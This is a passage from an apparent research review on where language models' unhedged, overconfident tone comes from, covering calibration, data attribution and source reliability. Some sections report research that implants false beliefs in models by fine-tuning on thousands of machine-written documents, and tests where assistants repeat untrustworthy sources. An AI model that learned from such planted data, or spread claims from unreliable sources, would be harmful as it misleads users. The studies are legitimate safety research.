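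TracVC's choice of documents is also a problem. It selects them by shared words and then scores them by gradients, a combination that two of its three authors, Schoenegger and Roth, now advise against. Its pretraining search used an existing index of Dolma v1.7, a public text collection. The paper lists Dolma v1.7 as the pretraining data for all three models, although they belong to two generations. The gradient method scores any document, even one the model never trained on, so if OLMo 2's developers used a different mixture of text, some of the "influential" documents had no influence on that model.

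Above all, the study traces a number that the model gave on request, but a user who asks how to keep bread fresh and gets an unhedged wrong answer hasn't asked for a probability. The search for confidence documents would also almost never find a content-farm explainer, because an article about bread is unlikely to contain words such as "probability" or "confidence". If one turned up at all, it would probably count as a content document, so a high ratio could mean that the model's confidence came from an inaccurate article on the right subject.

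OLMo2-13B had a higher ratio on questions it answered correctly, as you would expect if it drew on relevant documents when it had them. The smaller models didn't show this pattern. When the researchers traced each model through the stages of post-training, using post-training documents, the ratio rose or fell but generally stayed on the same side of 1. They suggest that pretraining may determine which side. This supports pretraining as the source only indirectly, because the test didn't compare different pretraining data.

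### Tracing style and stock phrases

Newer work deals with style more directly. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained one small model on Wikipedia summaries and another on books from Project Gutenberg. For a sentence generated by a model, their method makes two altered copies of that model, one more likely to generate the sentence and one less likely. It then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies.

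To check a method's choices, the researchers trained the original model for one extra step on the passages the method had picked and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. The table shows the average size of this change, whether up or down, as a percentage.

| Passages picked by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2 | 9 | 43 | 43 |
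| Word matching | 159 | 68 | 76 | 104 |
| TrackStar, a gradient method | 4 | 10 | 62 | 61 |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 134 | 77 | 98 | 471 |

Word matching did well on Wikipedia, where facts matter most and the style is fairly uniform, but it fell far behind the new method on the books, which vary more in style. The new method's lead on the books grew as it picked more passages, and the researchers conclude that the influence of style is spread over many passages. For four sentences, they also retrained the book model without the passages each method had picked. Removing the new method's picks raised the loss on those sentences most.

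Literary style is much broader than certainty and includes an author's vocabulary and favorite subjects, and these models are tiny. Even so, the results are a warning for studies such as TracVC. Ten documents chosen by shared words are probably a poor sample of whatever taught a model its tone, and TrackStar, which also compares gradients, did only slightly better than chance on the books. (The researchers ran it without one of its usual corrections, which may have held it back.)

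The most convincing evidence tracing a particular phrase to training text comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). They studied Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose developers published all of its post-training data. The model often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". That phrase appeared in more than 100,000 of its training examples, including 93% of the examples with the same two-part format.

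When the researchers deleted the phrase "I hope it is correct" from the examples and retrained the model, it never used the phrase. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mix. The habit therefore came from post-training and not from the web. The model had learned to attach an apparent expression of doubt to a format, whether or not there was any reason for doubt.

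The same paper traces a confident falsehood to Tülu 3's post-training data, which includes about 250 examples that correct a false premise, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. After training on them, the model also wrongly told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples and found that using fewer made such errors less common. Adding examples that accept a true premise also reduced the errors.

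The examples behind this error were accurate, and their writers knew that Watt didn't invent the airplane. The model copied the form of the correction without the knowledge that justified it, much as the mismatch view predicts. These examples made up only about 0.03% of the 940,000 in the data, so a small amount of text can evidently shape how a model answers if its format closely matches what users ask. Content-farm explainers also match the format of users' questions, but models are trained on them during pretraining, among vastly more text, so they may have far less effect than post-training examples do.

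### What a study of content farms would need

An attribution study of content farms would need a model whose exact pretraining text is public. Researchers would then label farm explainers in that text, along with accurate explainers that cover the same subjects just as plainly. If both groups pushed the model equally towards plain statements, the farms' inaccuracy would not explain the effect.

They would also need to isolate tone from subject matter. One way is to trace the difference between two versions of the same claim:

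f = log p("Cold air slows staling") − log p("Cold air probably slows staling")

A document that teaches the model about bread should raise both probabilities and leave f about the same, while one that teaches it to leave out "probably" should raise f. This resembles the subtraction that worked for toxicity. Researchers would have to calculate f for many claims and separate the true ones from the false ones. Text that raised f only for true claims would be teaching the model when to sound sure, but text that raised it for both would be teaching the model to sound sure whether or not it is right.

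Searching by shared words would miss most of the relevant documents, because an explainer about car batteries could affect the tone of an answer about bread. Scoring large random samples from each group would be better. Researchers could also search by how documents are written. Murray and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of every training example, such as "claims uncertainty", and then searched those descriptions instead of the text. The same technique could find pages that give advice without qualification, whatever their subject.

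Even good scores would only help researchers choose which text to test. Matlin and colleagues distinguish estimating which data contributed to a behavior from showing that changing the data changes the behavior, which requires a controlled comparison. Here that would mean training one set of models with the farm articles, another with accurate and equally plain articles in their place, and a third with the same number of random pages replaced. Researchers would then measure how often each set hedges on the questions it gets right and on those it gets wrong.

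Cost would limit such a test to fairly small models. That could bias the result against the content-farm explanation, because most of a small model's confident errors would come from missing knowledge, regardless of what text it was trained on.

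## Are models already overconfident before post-training?

If web text teaches models to sound too sure, the problem should already appear in base models, which have had no other training. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing a base model's accuracy with its token probabilities or sampling confidence, and base models are well calibrated on most of these tests. They are much less well calibrated when asked to state their confidence in words or percentages.

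### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Pretraining can produce calibration without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a base model answers thousands of trivia questions many times each. On some of them, 70% of its answers agree, but the common answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model gives the common answer a probability of q, and we count all the other answers as one group, its average penalty on these questions is

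−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.696 at q = 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at q = 0.6. The model would therefore do better if it gave the common answer a little less often on questions like these, and training tends to lower q until it reaches 0.6.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop this idea into a theory. They prove that a model's most common answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, since lowering the penalty is all that pretraining does, but they have only partial proofs.

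The adjustment can be hard to learn because a model writes one token at a time and has no single setting for its confidence. Asked where a little-known French chemist was born, a model might answer "Paris", "She was born in Paris" or "It was Paris". To make all of these answers rarer, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, before it has named any city. That requires it to predict, from the question alone, how often it would name Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can predict the meaning of its own answer, even if it can't determine whether that answer is correct.

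### Testing the prediction

The researchers tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school mathematics, mostly competition-level mathematics, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. Five example answers in each prompt led the models to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. They measured sampling confidence from 50 answers to each question and compared it with how often the most common answer was right.

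Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Size and accuracy made little difference to calibration. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers to a hard question vary. Kalai and colleagues' proof about rarely mentioned birthdays implies that a calibrated model can still make many mistakes.

Step-by-step reasoning made calibration worse in mathematics. The theory predicts this because a model can't predict its answer to a long problem before working through it. But the base models became underconfident rather than overconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave other answers. If 25 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong ones, the sampling confidence is only 50%.

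Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly. They gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a little extra training to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, which answers they would have given in their samples in each of the three answer styles. Models that learned to predict their answers accurately in a given style were also well calibrated in that style, and the large prediction errors came mainly from step-by-step reasoning. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and style, but it is what the theory predicts.

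Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, one further trained on example answers, and one that then also went through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favor answers that judges preferred over answers they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Training on example answers uses the same penalty as pretraining, but DPO doesn't, so the argument that training removes the gap doesn't apply to DPO.

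### Other studies of base models

The usual view in the field, repeated in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsens their calibration. Newer work mostly supports this and extends it to open-ended questions.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, found that Olmo 3 and Marin were well calibrated before pretraining had finished. They tested versions of both models saved at different points in training. For each question, they added up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning and took the largest total as the model's confidence. On trivia and *Jeopardy!* questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was between about 0.02 and 0.07.

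Much of this calibration seems to come from recognizing which questions are hard. When Wang and colleagues applied an earlier version's confidence to a later version's answers, it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On the trivia questions, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 83% to 85% of the time, compared with 88% to 90% when each version supplied its own confidence. When one version got a question right and another got it wrong, the version that was right was more confident only about two-thirds of the time, where guessing would give half. A base model's confidence is therefore a better guide to whether a question is hard than to whether that particular model has learned the answer.

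Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, had base models score the answers that their post-trained versions wrote. On trivia questions, the Olmo 2 7B assistant had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 by its own token probabilities, whereas its base model had an ECE of 0.03 on the same answers. On two other sets of factual questions, the base models had much higher ECEs, between 0.21 and 0.32, but were still better calibrated than the assistants. Part of that error may come from the confidence measure, which averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If nine predictable tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the date has a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.92, even though the date is the only part in doubt.

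These studies differ on how much training on example answers harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this stage did less damage than DPO. But Tan and colleagues found that Olmo 2's ECE was already 0.16 after this stage, and rose only to 0.20 with DPO and 0.21 in the final version. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, also found that training on example answers alone made several models overconfident on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They suggest that this training makes a model's internal representations less varied, which weakens its calibration on unfamiliar questions.

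Those results don't necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training text. Example dialogues cover a much narrower range of material than the web, so a model could be well calibrated on questions like those in the dialogues but overconfident on an exam.

Confidence estimated by sampling a model's answers also depends on the question's wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, note that a model may give a very different spread of answers if you ask who succeeded Arthur Balfour as British prime minister rather than who was prime minister after him. They found that sampling answers to several paraphrases made a model's uncertainty better at predicting whether it was right. A model that looks calibrated over a whole test may therefore still give an unreliable confidence for any single wording.

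### A calibrated model that never sounds unsure

Suppose a base model says that the French chemist was born in Paris in 70% of its samples, in Lyon in 20% and in Nice in 10%, and that these probabilities are calibrated over many similar questions. Every sample is a plain statement, such as "She was born in Lyon."

The model's uncertainty is visible if someone asks the question 50 times, but not if they ask once. Over many such questions, a single answer will be right only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If readers take a plain statement to mean 95% confidence, they will overestimate its accuracy by 41 percentage points, even though the model's distribution is perfectly calibrated.

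Nakkiran and colleagues didn't design their tests to detect this problem. Their example answers set the style of the model's answers, and their method reduced each full sentence to a short answer, so it would presumably have treated "Paris" and "probably Paris" as the same. They also exclude stated confidence from the scope of their work.

Grouping answers by whether they contain a hedge, instead of by city, extends their argument to hedging. It then predicts, as the imitation explanation does, that a model should hedge about as often as the writers of similar text did, even when it is guessing. Its hedges would be calibrated to the writers' doubts rather than to its own chance of being wrong.

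Nobody seems to have tested this extension, and it doesn't mean that base models always sound sure. A prompt like a forum thread should produce more hedges than one like an encyclopedia. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also found that base models preferred weakeners to strengtheners, though a base model can hedge often and still hedge in the wrong places.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide the best evidence that well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee well-calibrated wording, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They measured confidence in four ways, and the table gives the average ECE over the six models.

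| Measure of confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Chosen phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The base models' probabilities for the option letters were well calibrated, but the percentages and phrases they produced were not. The largest base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an ECE of 0.03 for its probability of "true", 0.17 for its stated percentage and 0.27 for its chosen phrase. Post-training made the calibration of the percentages and phrases worse in all six models.

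The test's unusual design probably exaggerates the problem. Except when they used the letter probabilities, the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong by design. A model that always answered "75%" would have an ECE of 0.5. Base models are also bad at following instructions and may produce a percentage just because it looks natural in that position. Still, their probabilities contained information about which options were right, and most of that information was missing from the words and numbers they wrote.

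A small amount of training can bring that information out. Wang and colleagues left untrained models' stated confidence out of their main tests because base models did badly at stating it in early experiments. They then used about 5,000 questions to train a small add-on that made the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9. When they tested the add-on on the same version of a model it was trained on, the ECE was about 0.03 or lower on new trivia and *Jeopardy!* questions. (They calculated the rating from the probabilities of all ten digits rather than from the single digit a user would see.) The add-on did much worse on biomedical questions, so the models had learned to report confidence on familiar kinds of question rather than in general.

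### Calibrated to the text, right or wrong

The argument for calibration also has a limit that matters more for content farms. In pretraining, an answer counts as correct if it matches the text, even if it is false. This makes little difference for most trivia questions, because text on the web usually matches the answer key, but it matters a great deal where a mistake is common.

Suppose 80% of the web pages about storing bread say that refrigeration keeps it fresh. A model with the lowest possible penalty would repeat that claim in 80% of its samples, matching the text perfectly. Its most common answer would then have a sampling confidence of 80% and be wrong. Asking again wouldn't help much, because most of the new answers would repeat the mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't cover such cases, and they would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a test built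 around common misconceptions.

However, models don't always reproduce errors as often as the errors appear in their training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that matched these frequencies would split its probability equally between the two. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave 59% of the probability to the correct solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it gave them 49%, slightly below half because the wrong solutions tended to be shorter.

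Models have more trouble learning random mistakes because they are hard to predict, but a consistent mistake can be as easy to learn as the truth. Krestnikov found one exception, and has no full explanation for it. With a different false rule, a model of the same size gave correct solutions a 56% share. In separate tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, making the errors predictable from the problem lowered the share for correct solutions from 55% to 43%.

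These were artificial mathematics problems, and even the largest models were small by current standards. If the pattern holds for web text, the harm from content farms would depend on whether they make the same mistakes as one another. A model could partly ignore the scattered errors of freelancers who each misremember a different date, but it would have more trouble ignoring a consistent error from writers who copy one another's bad advice about bread. Machine-written farms may be worse, because thousands of sites can use the same few models and repeat their errors.

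### Consequences for the rival explanations

These studies give some support to the reward explanation, because sampling confidence and token probabilities generally become less calibrated after post-training. A base model that named three different cities may become an assistant that names Paris almost every time, so asking repeatedly no longer reveals much doubt. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that base models already expressed confidence badly, which fits poorly with the strongest version of the explanation, in which post-training alone creates misplaced certainty. Their test, with three wrong options out of four, can't show how often those models would sound too sure in ordinary writing.

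The mismatch explanation fits the contrast between probabilities and wording especially well. A base model's answers about the chemist can vary because it hasn't learned her birthplace, but each answer copies the unhedged wording of a biographer who had looked it up. Good calibration also makes the mismatch easier to correct, because the model already has much of the information needed to hedge in the right places.

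The evidence about content farms is mostly indirect. The base models in these studies were trained on large web collections that probably included some farm articles, yet they were well calibrated on most of the trivia and mathematics tests. Any farm text in the training data doesn't seem to have made their probabilities badly overconfident on those subjects. It could still have influenced their wording, but none of the studies compared models trained with and without it.

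The studies also didn't test household advice, eHow's specialty, where content farms may supply much of the available text. Sampling a base model's answers to these questions should help distinguish copied errors from missing knowledge. If the model learned a false claim from many farms, most of its answers should repeat it. If it never learned the fact, its wrong answers should vary, even if they all sound equally sure.

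## Do models learn to discount unreliable text?

Content farms would do little harm if models learned to recognize them and give their claims less weight. Experiments show that models can learn something like this when unreliable text carries a clear label or when its claims conflict with most other text. Content-farm articles carry no such label and look much like reliable ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether models discount farm text, so the evidence comes from artificial tags, invented biographies, social media posts and deliberately false documents.

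A model could discount a source by learning less from it during training. It could also learn its claims but leave them out when answering a serious question.

### Random tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model absorbs less from a source that has been wrong before. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. "What did xyz do?" might be a question about Cleopatra.
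2. They wrote definitions, each made of a random six-character tag, an alias and a name. One tag always came with correct definitions. Another always came with false ones, so if it introduced "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc fitted somebody else.
3. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the definitions and the questions.
4. They fine-tuned it again on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. This time every definition was correct.
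5. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model did better on aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model must have learned which one was reliable in the first round of training, and nothing in the second round rewarded it for using that knowledge. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

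The likely explanation involves gradients. After the first round, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the gradients of questions about the same alias. A training step on one of these definitions therefore helped the model answer the questions more than a step on a definition with the unreliable tag did. The researchers measured this difference in alignment but don't know what causes it.

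This kind of discounting may leave the model with no record of a claim's source when it answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to detect which tag had introduced the alias that appeared in a question. The classifier failed with the main experiment's word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. If web text works the same way, a model may lack the information that would lead it to hedge a claim it learned from a content farm.

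The experiment fine-tuned models on artificial facts, which is very different from pretraining them on the web. The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, so it could be stronger in today's much larger models. The model also didn't fully discount the false definitions. After the first round, it did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with none, which means it had absorbed some of the falsehoods.

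In the second round, the researchers included a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. They can't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two rounds into one. But if models trust unfamiliar sources by default, a content farm could escape a bad reputation by moving to a new web address.

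The other result comes from a version in which the tags were only mostly accurate. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions with that tag more than the correct definitions with the unreliable tag, so the tags influenced it more than the evidence in the questions did.

### A truthful voice

Joshi and colleagues studied the other possibility, that a model has learned both true and false answers and gives one or the other depending on the kind of author it is imitating. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the idea that blood type affects personality. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot based on Meta's Llama, on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers on these 164 questions and on a separate test of misconceptions.

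| Extra training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| Ordinary search questions | 38 | 21 | 49 |

The training questions had little to do with the test questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, shouldn't help a model answer a question about weather and climate. Joshi and colleagues therefore think the training switched the model to a truthful voice it already had. Training on a quarter as many examples worked about as well, which fits that view. Training on the ordinary questions didn't help.

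The evidence is better for an untruthful voice than for a truthful one. On the separate test, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10, while training on false answers lowered it by 23. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA could also come from a shortcut. Many of its questions contain a false premise, so a model can score well by learning to answer "no". (Tülu 3 picked up a similar habit and began to correct premises that were true.)

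In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested what kind of training text a model needs to learn such voices. They invented arithmetic operators, each with one true and one false meaning, such as adding and subtracting. They wrote equations from several imaginary authors, trained small models on them from scratch, and then had the models predict how an author would use an operator that author had never used in the training text.

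When some authors were right about nearly everything and others about almost nothing, the model predicted that a reliable author would be right about the new operator. It showed no such pattern when each author was right about some operators and wrong about others. In that case, it even predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator.

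Content farms fit neither arrangement well. In this experiment, the truthful authors were right 80% to 100% of the time and the untruthful ones 0% to 20%. A content farm that is right 80% of the time would count as truthful, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could tell it apart from an encyclopedia that is right 95% of the time.

The model also had an easier task than one trained on web pages would, because every equation began with its author's name. With web pages, a model mostly has to infer from the text who wrote them.

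### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers could supply the missing name by putting each page's web address before its text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes doing this for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% uses ordinary text so that the finished model also works without addresses.

Adding web addresses to training text seems to help models learn. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched the average score, across nine tests, of one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Adding quality scores or topic labels instead made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only detailed labels speed up training.

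The failure of quality scores is surprising if the aim is to teach a model which pages are reliable. It is possibly because a classifier computes the score from the text, mostly from its style and subject, so the score adds little that the model couldn't infer from the text. An address adds information that the text may lack. If one site keeps contradicting the others, a model could in principle learn to treat its address like the unreliable tag.

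None of these results shows that models learn to discount unreliable text. They measure how fast a model improves on general tests, and an address could help just by revealing a page's subject. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that training with labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. This could matter in practice because users' questions are usually short and come without an address.

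### When the mistake is common

Without labels, a model has to rely on how claims fit with the rest of its training text. Krestnikov's small models partly ignored random errors in mathematics even when the errors outnumbered the correct solutions. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the models gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get if they matched frequencies.

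However, when 60% of the solutions followed the same false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, they preferred the false solution in 90%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names throughout, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

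TruthfulQA became well known because real models seemed to behave this way. According to Joshi and colleagues, the 2021 paper found that models repeated human misconceptions and that larger models were generally less truthful. A 2022 follow-up found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size.

The old result is a poor guide to current models. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, scored 85 on TruthfulQA when it revised its answers using retrieved documents, which is not part of the ordinary test. Having a model first judge how trustworthy the documents were raised the score by only 0.16 points.

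Even a high score on an ordinary run wouldn't show that a model had learned to discount unreliable pages. The questions have been public for years, and many web pages now explain the right answers. Post-training could also explain a high score, since a few hundred examples were enough to greatly raise Alpaca's.

### Junk posts and false documents

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of bad text more directly in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* by continuing the training of four small models on posts from Twitter/X. In one version, junk meant short posts with more than 500 likes, shares and replies, and the comparison group was long posts with none. In the other, GPT-4o mini sorted posts into junk and high-quality text, counting sensational claims and clickbait as junk. All the models then had the same brief post-training.

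Training on the junk posts made the model perform worse. On difficult school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 57% after training on short, popular posts and 72% after training on the comparison group. For sensational posts, it scored 68%, compared with 77% for the comparison group. In most of the failures, the model skipped some or all of its reasoning. Further post-training on ten times as many examples reversed only part of the decline.

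The main experiments tested reasoning, reading of long texts, safety and personality, but did not measure confidence or calibration. A model that skips its reasoning may well give wrong answers without hedging. The study did not measure this, and personality scores for traits such as narcissism are not a substitute for measuring it.

These posts also differ greatly from explainers, which are long, orderly and rarely popular. The version based on content is somewhat closer to the difference between a farm and a good website. In that version, replacing only a fifth of the junk with better posts brought the science score back to 78%. Farm articles are always mixed with other text in pretraining, so any similar damage would probably be much smaller.

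Training on deliberately false documents comes closer to the problem with content farms. Researchers who want a model to act as if a false claim were true can have another model write thousands of articles that take the claim for granted, then fine-tune on them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, report that earlier work by Slocum and colleagues found the resulting beliefs to be deep. The models applied them to related questions and kept to them when challenged. ("Belief" here means only that a model behaves as if the claim were true.)

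Sutradhar and Roger used this method to give 25 copies of Qwen3-8B one false belief each, with 10,000 documents per belief. The documents included news articles and textbook passages, and a final edit removed any hedging or hint of the truth. The models learned to assert false claims as established knowledge, often with invented supporting details. This is the clearest demonstration that training on plain, confident, false text can make a model answer in the same way.

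The Qwen experiment doesn't show that the documents' tone mattered, because it included no comparison with documents that made the same false claims hesitantly. The documents also all agreed with each other and far outnumbered the articles on most content-farm topics. Bad advice about bread appears online alongside good advice, but Qwen saw no corrections during this training.

The researchers mainly wanted to tie such beliefs to a label. They trained one model on documents about many false claims and put each claim in a special tag before its document. The goal was for the model to accept a claim when it appeared in the tag and to be unaffected otherwise.

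They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. With the tag present, all three produced the same level of belief in the false claims within 64 steps. Without the tag, the model's beliefs stayed at their original level at the lowest rate, but it began to accept the false claims at the two higher rates.

A label can therefore confine false claims, but only under some training conditions. The researchers chose the lowest rate because it kept the claims confined, while a developer training on the whole web chooses a rate for many other reasons. The tag also differed from a warning because it stated the claim and told the model to treat it as fact. Content-farm articles have no tag, so their claims have even less to confine them.

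### Unreliable sources in a prompt

Many more studies put unreliable documents in a prompt and test whether a trained assistant accepts their claims. Their results are only indirect evidence about training. A model given documents in a prompt can see each one and its source when it answers, and can compare them. During training, each document changes the parameters slightly, and the model can no longer see it when a user asks a question. Post-training also teaches assistants to use whatever documents they are given. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put their tagged definitions in the prompt, the model used them as expected, but it didn't show the difference between reliable and unreliable tags that it had learned in training.

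Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave assistants invented documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, each with a web address. When the answer appeared only in an untrustworthy document, GPT-4o repeated it more than 99% of the time, despite instructions to ignore such sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best assistant at this task, still did so in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the source. The assistants did far better when a trustworthy document contradicted an untrustworthy one, and OpenAI's o3 was usually wrong less than 10% of the time.

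When asked, all the models could identify which sources were more trustworthy, but they didn't consistently act on this. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the source-sensitivity view, because a model that has learned that content farms are unreliable may not use that knowledge when it answers.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested twelve AI search systems on invented search results, varying separately whether a page looked trustworthy and whether its facts were right, two properties that usually go together. Several systems hardly reacted to appearance. Search-R1, a small open system, answered between 78% and 80% of the questions correctly whether the accurate pages came from reputable-looking sites or from obvious fake-news sites. Versions of GPT-5 mini were more cautious with the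 disreputable pages, either declining to answer more often or searching until they ran out of attempts.

Pages that looked trustworthy but had wrong facts, much like polished content-farm articles, misled the systems more than irrelevant pages did. DR-Tulu, another open system, gave wrong answers 59% of the time when every page was false and 34% when every page was about something else.

A claim of expertise can also mislead models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) retested four models on multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly. The models switched to a wrong option 41% of the time when told that a subject expert had chosen it, compared with 12.5% when told that most people had. Deferring to an expert is often sensible, but a content farm can write "experts recommend" without consulting one.

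In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the weaker source was enough to reverse that preference.

### Style in place of a label

Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models usually learn from text without any record of its source, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a model can use style this way. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts. One set might be written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, with five versions of each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both sets and checked which facts it assigned higher probability.

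The model preferred facts from newspapers to those from novels in 64% of cases and to those from social media posts in 61%. It preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text in 60%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The preference for newspapers remained when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching styles. In a separate set of models, the larger ones had a stronger preference for newspapers.

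Li and colleagues suspected that models favor a style because its claims tend to agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral biographies that supported one group's claims more often. The model began to favor that group's claims even about people for whom there was no such support. It had no preference when the two groups had equal support. The researchers also removed the model's original preference for newspapers over novels by supporting both equally, and reversed it by supporting the novels nine times as often.

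So a model can use style in place of a label when unreliable text looks different from reliable text and often contradicts other pages. Novels and careless forum posts meet those conditions. A typical eHow article is impersonal and correctly spelled, so a model would probably learn its claims more readily than those of a badly typed forum post that contradicts it, even if a professional baker wrote the post.

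Suppose half the explainers on a subject come from content farms, and that farms get 80% of their claims right while reference sites get 95% right. A claim from an average explainer then has an 87.5% chance of being true. If 80% of farm articles and 90% of reference articles have a tidy style, a tidy article has a 47% chance of coming from a farm and its claims have an 88% chance of being true, so the style is almost useless as a clue. Other habits of content farms, such as stuffing titles with search terms, could still help identify them.

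Now suppose that stuffed titles appear on 40% of farm articles and 2% of reference articles. An article with such a title has a 95% chance of coming from a farm, but its claims have an 81% chance of being true. Even a model that recognized farms almost perfectly would have reason to discount their claims only a little. In the main experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, one tag always marked correct text and the other always marked incorrect text, which made the difference much easier to learn. Pretraining provides far more examples, so a model might still learn a 15-point difference in accuracy, but nobody has shown that it does.

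The website detector built by He, Govindan and colleagues shows that machine-written farms have distinctive stylistic patterns, which a language model could also learn to recognize. But these patterns would be a useful warning only if the sites were less accurate than others, and the fact-checkers who examined new machine-written websites found no increase in false claims.

A model that favors styles whose claims agree with other text will favor the content farms' style on subjects where most pages come from farms that copy one another.

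None of these experiments counted hedges. A model that discounted every content farm could still learn an unhedged tone from newspapers and reference works.

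## How post-training changes the tone

Most of the evidence suggests that the usual post-training methods strengthen a base model's unhedged tone, whatever text that tone came from, largely because the scores used in training penalize expressions of doubt.

### The chatbots of 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 MMLU questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the Llama 2 chat models, using 49 different instructions. Without special instructions, about 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker, meaning words that express certainty or doubt. When the models were told to say how certain they were, 65% of the answers did.

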